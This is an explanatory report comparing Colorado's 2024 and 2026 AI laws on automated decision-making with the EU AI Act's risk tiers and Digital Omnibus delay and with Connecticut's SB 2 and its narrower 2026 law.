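# Colorado's March 2026 AI framework and the move away from EU-style risk-based regulation

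## What Colorado changed, and two ways to regulate automated decisions

On 17 March 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, which Governor Jared Polis had set up five months earlier, unanimously proposed replacing the broadest state law on artificial intelligence in the United States. That law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was enacted in May 2024 but never took effect. Legislators amended the group's draft bill (the March framework) and passed it as Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act). Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and its duties apply from 1 January 2027.

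Both laws cover companies, schools and public agencies that use software to help decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical treatment. The 2024 Act would have required these organizations to look for discrimination in their software and reduce it, even if no one had complained. The 2026 Act drops that duty. The remaining duties are mostly to the person affected by the decision, who must be told that software is in use, given an explanation after a bad result, and given a chance to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) places the March framework closer to data privacy statutes than to the EU AI Act, which sets heavier duties for riskier uses of AI.

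The unanimous vote was a bargain between groups that disagreed. MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor's Support* lists consumer groups, hospitals and school districts among the working group's members. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), the members met behind closed doors, and their disputes often set business and technology interests against labor and civil-rights advocates. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 Act, said in KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) that the "yes" votes came with many caveats. The bill still passed less than two weeks after its introduction, with final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

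The main dates are these:

- 17 May 2024: Polis signs the 2024 Act, with a start date of 1 February 2026.
- 28 August 2025: after a special session, Polis signs a delay to 30 June 2026.
- October 2025: Polis convenes the working group.
- 17 March 2026: the group releases the March framework.
- 14 May 2026: Polis signs the 2026 Act, which repeals and replaces the 2024 Act.
- 11 August 2026: the attorney general files draft rules under the 2026 Act.
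- 26 October 2026: the attorney general's office holds a public hearing on the rules.
- 1 January 2027: the duties in the 2026 Act begin.

### How software comes to score people

A company that sells hiring tools might build one from records of past applicants and how they turned out. It fits a statistical model to find which features went along with a good result, and the model can then score any new application. An employer who buys the tool feeds in applications and gets back a ranked list, and the recruiter may open only the top twenty. A landlord can do much the same with rental and credit histories, a lender with repayment records, and a hospital or health insurer with medical records and past claims.

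*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) recounts how vendors and other enthusiasts present automated decision systems as faster and cheaper than human decision makers, and possibly more accurate and less biased. The people being evaluated may not know that a system was used. A rejection may look the same to a prospective tenant whether a property manager read the file or a program scored it.

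Laws in this area split responsibility between the developer, which makes or substantially changes an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. The EU calls the developer a "provider". In the hiring example, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Each has information the other lacks. The developer knows what data went into the model and where it tends to fail, and the deployer knows which applicants it turned down. Both Colorado laws therefore require developers to give deployers documentation about the system.

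These laws apply only to consequential decisions, which are decisions about a person's access to, or terms for, such things as a job, home, loan, insurance, schooling, health care or public benefits. Most business software therefore falls outside them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one. "High-risk" is the general term for a system that a law subjects to extra duties because of its use. For example, a model that ranks job applicants would be high-risk even if it shared nearly all its code with a model that ranks songs, which would not be.

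The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of "high-risk" systems. It defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or prediction, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The Act applies only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A ranking that determines which résumés a recruiter opens would meet that test even though a human does the hiring, but a program that only books the interviews would not. California's ADMT rules also start on 1 January 2027, but as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, so a recruiter who properly weighs the output alongside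 other information can take the tool out of their scope.

### The harm that lawmakers feared

Sponsors of Colorado's 2024 AI law said its goal was to prevent discrimination. The law did not target deepfakes or fraud, KUNC reported. It defines "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful differential impact on one, that results from the use of an AI system.

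The word "impact" is important there because a model can disadvantage a group without any data on who belongs to it. Suppose a tenant-screening model learns from past evictions, and landlords in one part of a city used to evict Black tenants more readily than white ones. The model has no data on race, but it does have addresses, and it learns to rate people from certain addresses as risky. This can happen without anyone at the software company or the landlord's office intending it. Kaminski lists this reproduction of existing bias alongside more ordinary failures: software that crashes, models that fit their training data too closely or too loosely, and systems that work well in one setting but fail badly in another.

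Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was already illegal. The usual argument for a new statute is that lawsuits are poorly suited to this kind of harm. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* explains that harms from AI tend to be systemic and to occur at scale, that litigants have trouble proving what caused them, and that some are still only risks of future injury. The rejected tenant in the example would first have to find out that a model existed. Then she would have to show that it treated people like her worse as a group, using records that only the landlord and the software company hold.

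### Two ways to regulate

One response is to make companies look for problems themselves. This is the risk-based model, which sorts AI uses by how much harm they could do and sets heavier duties for the riskier ones, mostly to be met before harm occurs. Under such a law, a bank that plans to use a model to approve loans would typically need a risk management program, meaning standing procedures and staff for finding and fixing problems. It would also write an impact assessment, a review of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks, before the model goes live and at intervals afterward. The law may also impose a general duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, so a bank that ignored an obvious problem would be in breach even if it had completed all the required paperwork.

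The main advantage of the risk-based approach is that someone has to examine the overall pattern of decisions. If the bank's model rejects qualified older applicants twice as often as qualified younger ones, no single applicant can see that, but a competent assessment should reveal it.

But risk regulation has weaknesses, and Kaminski devotes much of her article to them. It typically assumes that the technology will be used and tries to fix it. It deals better with harms that people can count than with those they can't. It can present a policy choice, such as how much disparity between groups is acceptable, as a technical one. And it usually doesn't compensate the people who were harmed. The 2024 Act also raised an obvious concern about incentives, because the deployer, or a contractor it hired, would have written the assessment of the deployer's own system.

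The other response, the individual-rights approach, gives the affected person ways to understand and challenge the decision. The bank tells applicants that it uses an automated system. If there is an adverse outcome, the bank has to explain what role the system played. An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces access to an opportunity or service, or gives materially worse terms. The applicant can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider. All of this except the initial notice happens after the decision.

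This approach works well for factual errors. An applicant whose file contains someone else's bankruptcy is best placed to spot it, and an impact assessment would not have caught it. The approach does much less about a biased model, because an applicant can learn that her data was right and that the system scored her low anyway, but she can't compare her score with anyone else's. Under the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 text, she can demand correction of the facts that went into the score but not of the score itself, and the deployer owes her human review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The approach also depends on people using these rights, and someone who has just lost an apartment may reasonably spend the time looking for another one.

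So the two approaches catch different errors, and a legislature can use both. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, combines risk regulation with individual rights, as Kaminski notes. So did the 2024 Act, which already contained notices, explanations, data correction and an appeal with human review. The 2026 rewrite removed most of the risk-based duties and kept a revised version of the rights, though descriptions of it can give the impression that Colorado swapped one system for another.

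Existing discrimination law still applies to decisions that involve software, so dropping the duty of care did not make a discriminatory hiring tool legal. Under both AI laws, the attorney general handles enforcement and individuals get no new right to sue. But the 2026 Act gives companies a right to cure, which lets them avoid civil penalties by fixing a violation within a set period after the attorney general notifies them. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, that period is 60 days and applies to violations that can still be fixed, in actions the attorney general brings before 2030.

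### Why Colorado became the test

A comprehensive AI law is one that covers many sectors and puts duties on both makers and users of AI. Most state AI laws are much narrower. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, for example, covers only conversational AI and a few particular dangers, such as a chatbot's replies to a user who talks about suicide. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* covers both this law and the 2026 Act.

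When Polis signed the 2024 Act, Colorado became the first state with a comprehensive AI law. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that he wrote to legislators about his reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. According to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead with New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026), the law had seemed likely to lead to many similar ones, but that momentum gave way to a more cautious, piecemeal approach.

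Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that legislators had turned away from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules for particular uses. About 9 percent of the bills the think tank tracked became law, and most of those dealt with government's own use of AI or with state investment and put no direct duties on industry. By the time of IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), state legislators had introduced at least 240 new AI bills, but cross-sector proposals similar to the EU AI Act had become even rarer.

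That left Colorado dealing with the question more or less alone and under pressure. Technology companies argued that the 2024 Act would stifle innovation and raise their costs, and StateScoop reported that these objections led to the special session and the delay of August 2025. President Donald Trump's administration was also pushing for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and Government Technology noted that his executive order on the subject specifically called out Colorado.

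The 2024 Act never operated, so Colorado offers no evidence on whether impact assessments and risk programs would have reduced discrimination there, or what they would have cost. It does offer evidence about politics, because the state enacted the risk-based model and then could not sustain it until the law's start date. The 2026 Act still covers seven fields of life and binds both developers and deployers, so it remains comprehensive by the definition above, though its duties are much lighter. How much of the risk-based model did Colorado give up? And should legislators in other states treat the outcome as a judgment on that model, or as the result of one state's circumstances?

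## The EU AI Act: duties that rise with the risk of the use

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the standard example of the risk-based model. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended it with a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to give companies more time to comply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the amended text.

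The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but a company rarely has to estimate either to find out which rules it must follow, because legislators did most of the sorting in advance by listing uses. The rules also apply to companies with no office in the EU, such as an American vendor whose software ranks job applicants in Dublin.

### The tiers

Article 5 bans some practices outright. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty to the same end. The article also bans social scoring, which it defines as rating people's behavior or personality in ways that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. It prohibits using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits,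 to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, or to infer someone's race, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack, and normally only after a judge or an independent authority approves.

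The high-risk tier comes next, and most of the Act's detailed duties belong to it.

Article 50 imposes transparency duties on certain systems. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties apply in addition to any others, so a chatbot that interviews and scores job candidates would have to meet both the transparency and high-risk rules.

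The Act places few duties on other uses of AI, such as spam filters. Companies must take some measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI, and can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. General-purpose models, the large models underlying chatbots and many other products, have a separate chapter of rules that the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces itself.

### How a system becomes high-risk

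An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), the AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must require an outside safety assessment.

The other route, and the one that matters for decisions about people, is a list in Annex III. It has eight areas:

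- biometrics, including remote identification and emotion recognition where these are legal
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water and electricity
- education, including admissions, grading and the detection of cheating in tests
- employment, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of workers
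- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The entries within these areas are specific. Credit scoring is listed, but detecting financial fraud and pricing car insurance are not. Private rental housing isn't listed either, so a tenant-screening tool would count only if it fit another entry, most plausibly the one on creditworthiness. The Commission can add uses under Article 7, but only within the eight areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Among other things, it has to consider whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome and how easily it can be reversed.

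Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general writing assistant is therefore not high-risk merely because a recruiter could paste résumés into it. But an employer that repurposes the assistant to rank applicants can become its provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties.

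Article 6(3) makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. The exception covers systems that do one of four things. The first is performing a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications by job number. The second is improving work a human has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's interview notes. The third is detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The fourth is doing preparatory work, which could include translating applications before anyone reads them.

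However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A tool that scores applicants from their résumés does this. Its vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the ranking is only preparatory and that a recruiter makes the final choice. Most software that rates individuals, the kind people tend to worry about, therefore cannot qualify for the exception.

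The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, show it to regulators on request, and enter the system in a public EU database. National regulators can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement for these exempt systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, refused and agreed only to simplify the requirement.

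Borderline cases may still be hard to judge. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but Kowalski (2026) still described them as a draft in August.

### What the provider must do

Under Article 9, a vendor that sells a tool for ranking job applicants must run a risk management system for as long as the product exists. The vendor identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse. After launch, it updates this assessment with what it learns from the tool's performance. It must first try to remove or reduce each risk through design, then add controls for what remains, and give the employer the information and, where needed, the training to use the tool safely. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", which the Act doesn't define. The vendor must also test the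 tool before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

Article 10 requires the data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps against them. To find out whether the tool scores an ethnic minority lower, the vendor needs to know who belongs to it, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. Article 4a permits it where no other data, including synthetic data, would be adequate, and requires the vendor to limit access and delete the data afterward. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to companies whose systems are not high-risk, though it doesn't oblige them to check for bias.

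Articles 11 to 14 require the vendor to build a tool that people can inspect and supervise. The vendor must write technical documentation before the sale and build in automatic logs. In its instructions, it must tell the employer how accurate the tool is, the known conditions under which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. It must also design the tool so that a human supervisor can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

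The provider must then show that it has met these requirements through a conformity assessment. For hiring tools, and for every other area of Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Annex VI, the provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match the documentation. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor, and AI in regulated products goes through the procedure in the relevant product law.

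After the assessment, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in the EU database. The vendor keeps the paperwork for ten years and repeats the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

So for most decisions about people, the main check before launch is a company's review of its own product, which is weaker than the phrase "conformity assessment" suggests. The review still has some value because the provider takes legal responsibility by signing, and regulators can demand the evidence later. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to more of Annex III if self-assessment proves inadequate.

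How strict these duties are will depend largely on technical standards. A vendor can't tell from the Act how accurate a hiring tool has to be or how to measure its accuracy. European standards organizations are supposed to supply that detail. Under Article 40, a provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without the standards, a provider has to decide for itself what the Act means by "appropriate", and a regulator may disagree.

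### What the deployer must do

The employer that buys the ranking tool has fewer duties, mostly in Article 26. It must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool in use and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants when such a system is used to help make decisions about them.

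Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, the Act's closest equivalent to the impact assessments that other risk-based laws require of deployers. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will probably affect, what specific harms they could suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change.

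Only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. An ordinary private employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants doesn't have to write one, so the analysis of risks to fundamental rights falls mainly on the vendor, which may know little about those applicants.

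### The right to an explanation, and the fines

The Act gives affected people one substantial right against the deployer. Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers all of Annex III except critical infrastructure. It applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant would probably qualify. The right applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, doesn't already provide it. Anyone who suspects a violation can also complain to the national regulator under Article 85.

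Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For companies other than smaller ones, the cap is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover:

| Violation | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7 percent |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, and transparency duties | €15 million | 3 percent |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to regulators | €7.5 million | 1 percent |

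A vendor with €2 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €60 million for selling a hiring tool that breaks the high-risk rules. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures.

The middle row covers breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26, but not breaches of the rules on fundamental rights impact assessments or the right to an explanation. Member states have to set the penalties for those, so a bank that skips its impact assessment may face quite different consequences in different countries.

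### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote for the agreed text on 16 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The timetable now looks like this, according to Cooley and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026):

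| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First set of prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content |
| New prohibitions | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
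| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay in its recitals, or explanatory preamble. The technical standards and the national authorities that would oversee the rules were both late. According to the recitals, starting on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the date could justify. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to its own decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will now begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, unless legislators postpone them again.

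The Omnibus kept the risk tiers. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the substance of Annex III is unchanged, with no new high-risk uses. The Omnibus narrowed the product rules somewhat. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes a narrower definition of "safety component" that excludes features that serve only convenience or efficiency.

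The law became stricter in one area, with new prohibitions on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

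The delay may also let more systems avoid the high-risk duties. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The original Act had this exemption too, but the delay gives companies another 16 months to qualify. The exemption covers a whole product type and model, not just the copies already sold. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could go on selling it to new customers in 2030 without doing a conformity assessment. Older systems for public authorities still have to comply by 2 August 2030.

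AI products change quickly, so many vendors will probably make a significant design change and lose the exemption within a few years. But the Act doesn't define a significant change in design, so the exemption's reach also depends on how regulators interpret the term. A vendor that only retrains its model on newer data has an incentive to argue that the design is the same.

The recitals also state that the amendments do not lower the level of protection. That is reasonable for most of the duties Annex III systems will eventually face, but the amendments do lower protection for a job applicant rejected in early 2027 by an employer using an unassessed system, although discrimination and data protection law still apply to that decision. Even the right to an explanation under Article 86 is of little use for now. The Omnibus didn't formally postpone it, but it applies to high-risk systems, and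 the rule that classifies a system as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models apply, but its high-risk duties do not. No provider has yet had to assess a hiring or credit-scoring tool under the Act, and no bank or public agency has had to file a fundamental rights impact assessment. There is no record of what those duties cost or how much discrimination they prevent.

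## Connecticut's bill, from the 2024 draft to the 2026 law

Much of the American version of the risk-based model comes from Connecticut. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, was the chief proponent of Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 in 2024, and Colorado enacted a similar bill that May. SB 2 failed in Connecticut's House of Representatives in 2024 and again in 2025, and the AI law that the state passed in 2026 leaves out nearly all of SB 2's duties for high-risk AI systems.

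### The legislators' group

Maroney was working on a privacy bill when he began talking to Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator who was doing the same in his state. According to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*, those conversations led to the idea of a multistate group in which legislators would share expertise, tactics for getting bills passed, and ways to make sure companies could comply. The plan dates to May 2023, and the group grew from more than 60 lawmakers to more than 200, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*.

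Several lawmakers asked the Future of Privacy Forum to act as a neutral go-between with experts from industry, civil society and universities, according to Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*. By October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) reported members from more than 45 states. It gave up the coordinating role in February 2025.

A vice president of Workday, which sells personnel software, said in Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024) that the company thought of some state lawmakers as a "shadow Congress" on AI. Shared language also came from outside the legislatures. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compares state bills with a "Workday Model Bill" and another model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

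In IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter, the group's members promised draft models for 2025 but added that a model written by some of them did not imply endorsement by the rest. The signatories included Kawasaki, Hughes, Maroney, Rodriguez and Brianna Titone, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 Act.

### What SB 2 shared with the EU Act

SB 2 changed repeatedly in the spring of 2024. *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) summarizes the version that the Senate passed in April, which resembled the EU Act in structure. It classified systems as high-risk based on their use, specifically if they made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. It divided duties between developers and deployers, and it relied on documentation, risk management and impact assessments. The first draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's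 *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already contained a definition of a general-purpose AI model that followed the EU's almost phrase for phrase.

Under the Senate's version, the vendor of a tool for ranking job applicants would have had to tell the employer about the tool's intended use, foreseeable risks, training data, possible biases and performance. The employer would have had to run a risk management program and write an impact assessment every year, and again after any substantial change to the tool. In requiring these assessments of all but some small businesses, SB 2 went further than the EU Act, which doesn't require a fundamental rights impact assessment from ordinary private employers. But SB 2 had no counterpart to the EU's conformity assessment, so the vendor would not have had to certify the tool before selling it.

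### What SB 2 changed

The EU Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in general, while SB 2 aimed its high-risk duties at algorithmic discrimination. For example, a hiring tool that scored people almost at random would probably fail the EU's accuracy requirement, but it would not breach SB 2's duty of care as long as its mistakes fell evenly across protected groups.

That duty of care was the largest departure from the EU text. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care, a standard American judges know from negligence cases. Companies had a good reason to write the assessments, because a company that carried out the bill's specific duties got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general would then have had to show that the company was careless despite carrying out those duties.

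The attorney general alone would have enforced the bill. Until 30 June 2026, companies would have had 60 days to cure a violation. They would also have had a defense if they found the violation through their own testing, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities would have kept its existing powers over discrimination, and Rice notes that the presumption of reasonable care would not have protected companies from the commission.

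The bill got broader as it moved through the Senate. The first draft covered only systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. Scherer (2024), testifying for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted the bill to cover any system that assists in making a decision. He noted that few companies were conducting audits or making disclosures under New York City's AI hiring law, which has a similarly narrow scope. The Senate settled on "substantial factor", meaning a factor that assists in making the decision and could alter its outcome.

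The Senate's version also gave people more rights. The first draft's section on deployers only required them to notify the person affected. By April, the bill would also have given anyone who received an adverse decision an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

### How closely Colorado followed

Rodriguez introduced Colorado's bill in April 2024, about two months after Connecticut's first draft. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) shares whole sentences with the substitute bill that the Connecticut General Assembly was considering:

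| Provision | Connecticut's substitute bill | Colorado's bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | A system "materially increases the risk" of "unjustified" differential treatment or impact, based on any of twelve listed traits or another protected one | The same, with the twelve traits in the same order, but "unlawful" instead of "unjustified" |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care from 1 July 2025, with a rebuttable presumption for companies that comply | The same |
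| Risk management program | Principles, processes and personnel to identify, document and "eliminate" risks | The same, but "mitigate" instead of "eliminate", with regular reviews added |

The changed words make some difference. "Unlawful" ties Colorado's definition to existing discrimination law, whereas "unjustified" could have covered a disparity that no other statute prohibits. A duty to mitigate risks is also easier to meet than a duty to eliminate them.

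Colorado's bill contained the four exceptions in Article 6(3) of the EU Act, in nearly the same words. Connecticut's substitute bill did not have them, so Colorado's drafters did not rely only on Connecticut. But the Colorado bill left out the EU's rule on profiling, which limits those exceptions. The vendor of a ranking tool could therefore have argued that its scores fell under the exception for preparatory tasks.

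Later changes kept the two bills similar. Colorado's bill first defined a substantial factor as a "key factor" in a human's decision. An amendment in the Colorado General Assembly replaced this with the Connecticut Senate's test, under which a substantial factor assists in making the decision and could alter its outcome. Both bills also ended up with a start date of 1 February 2026.

### Two defeats in the House

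Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 along party lines on 24 April 2024, by a vote of 24 to 12 according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CBIA, the state's main business association, complained in *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* that the definition of a consequential decision had already changed multiple times. The bill reached the House calendar on 25 April, according to Plural Policy's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the House never voted on it. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like the senators who passed it, opposed the bill because he worried about its effect on the AI industry, a concern Andrews describes in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation*.

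Maroney brought the bill back in 2025. The April version, described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025), kept the duty of reasonable care and extended it to "integrators", companies that build someone else's system into their own products. The drafters now borrowed from Colorado's 2024 Act, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined algorithmic discrimination in much the same way.

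Consumer groups wanted a stronger bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the bill, MLex reported, but Consumer Reports feared that companies could use the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor" to escape responsibility. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* criticized overbroad exemptions and defenses in AI drafts from Connecticut, Texas and the multistate group, and called for giving individuals the right to sue.

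On 14 May 2025, however, the Senate adopted an amendment, sponsored by Maroney and several Republicans, that replaced the bill's entire text. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) reports that the amendment removed many of the duties on developers, integrators and deployers, along with the rules for general-purpose AI. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research lists the remaining requirements for high-risk systems as disclosures, a chance to correct information, and an appeal against adverse decisions. Colorado's working group settled on a similar set of rights ten months later.

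CBIA was still not satisfied. The amendment had also removed nearly all the exemptions, so every business would have had to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI. The House did not vote on the narrower bill either.

Maroney told Andrews that people had to recognize the political realities around AI. He said he might have to change how he talked about his goals, but would keep fighting for them. He still hoped for general transparency requirements, similar to the rules on significant profiling that Connecticut had added to its privacy law that year.

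### What the 2026 law kept

Connecticut's third attempt, Senate Bill 5, became law as Public Act 26-15. Its official title is *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and one of its House supporters called it the C.A.R.T. Act. The Senate passed it 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17 (LegiScan, *CT SB00005*, 2026). Lamont signed it on 27 May 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history.

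Most of the law's 74 pages are about other subjects, including companion chatbots, social media feeds for minors, whistleblowers at AI companies and an online AI academy. Its rules for automated decisions in the private sector cover only employment:

| Duty | SB 2 as the Senate passed it in 2024 | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and others | Jobs only |
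| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | State agencies only |
| Information from the developer | Risks, training data, possible biases, performance and more | What the employer needs for its notices |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation, correction and human appeal | Yes | No |

The main surviving duty is to give notice. An employer must tell a person in writing that it uses a tool before the tool's output becomes a substantial factor in hiring, promoting, disciplining or dismissing them. The notice must include the tool's trade name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it processes, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. Employers must also disclose when an applicant or worker is interacting with such a tool, unless this is obvious. The vendor can take over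 these duties by contract, and either the employer or the vendor can withhold trade secrets if it says that it is doing so and explains why. The law excludes decisions about scheduling and productivity monitoring, whereas the EU Act treats monitoring workers' performance as high-risk.

A rejected job applicant in Hartford may know which program scored her, but this law gives her no right to learn why she was turned down or to have a person review the decision. These provisions do not cover rejected tenants.

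These duties apply to tools deployed on or after 1 October 2027. Because the law defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, an employer could argue that a tool it was using before that date is exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. He may offer companies 60 days to cure violations, but only those that occur by the end of 2027, three months after the duties start to apply.

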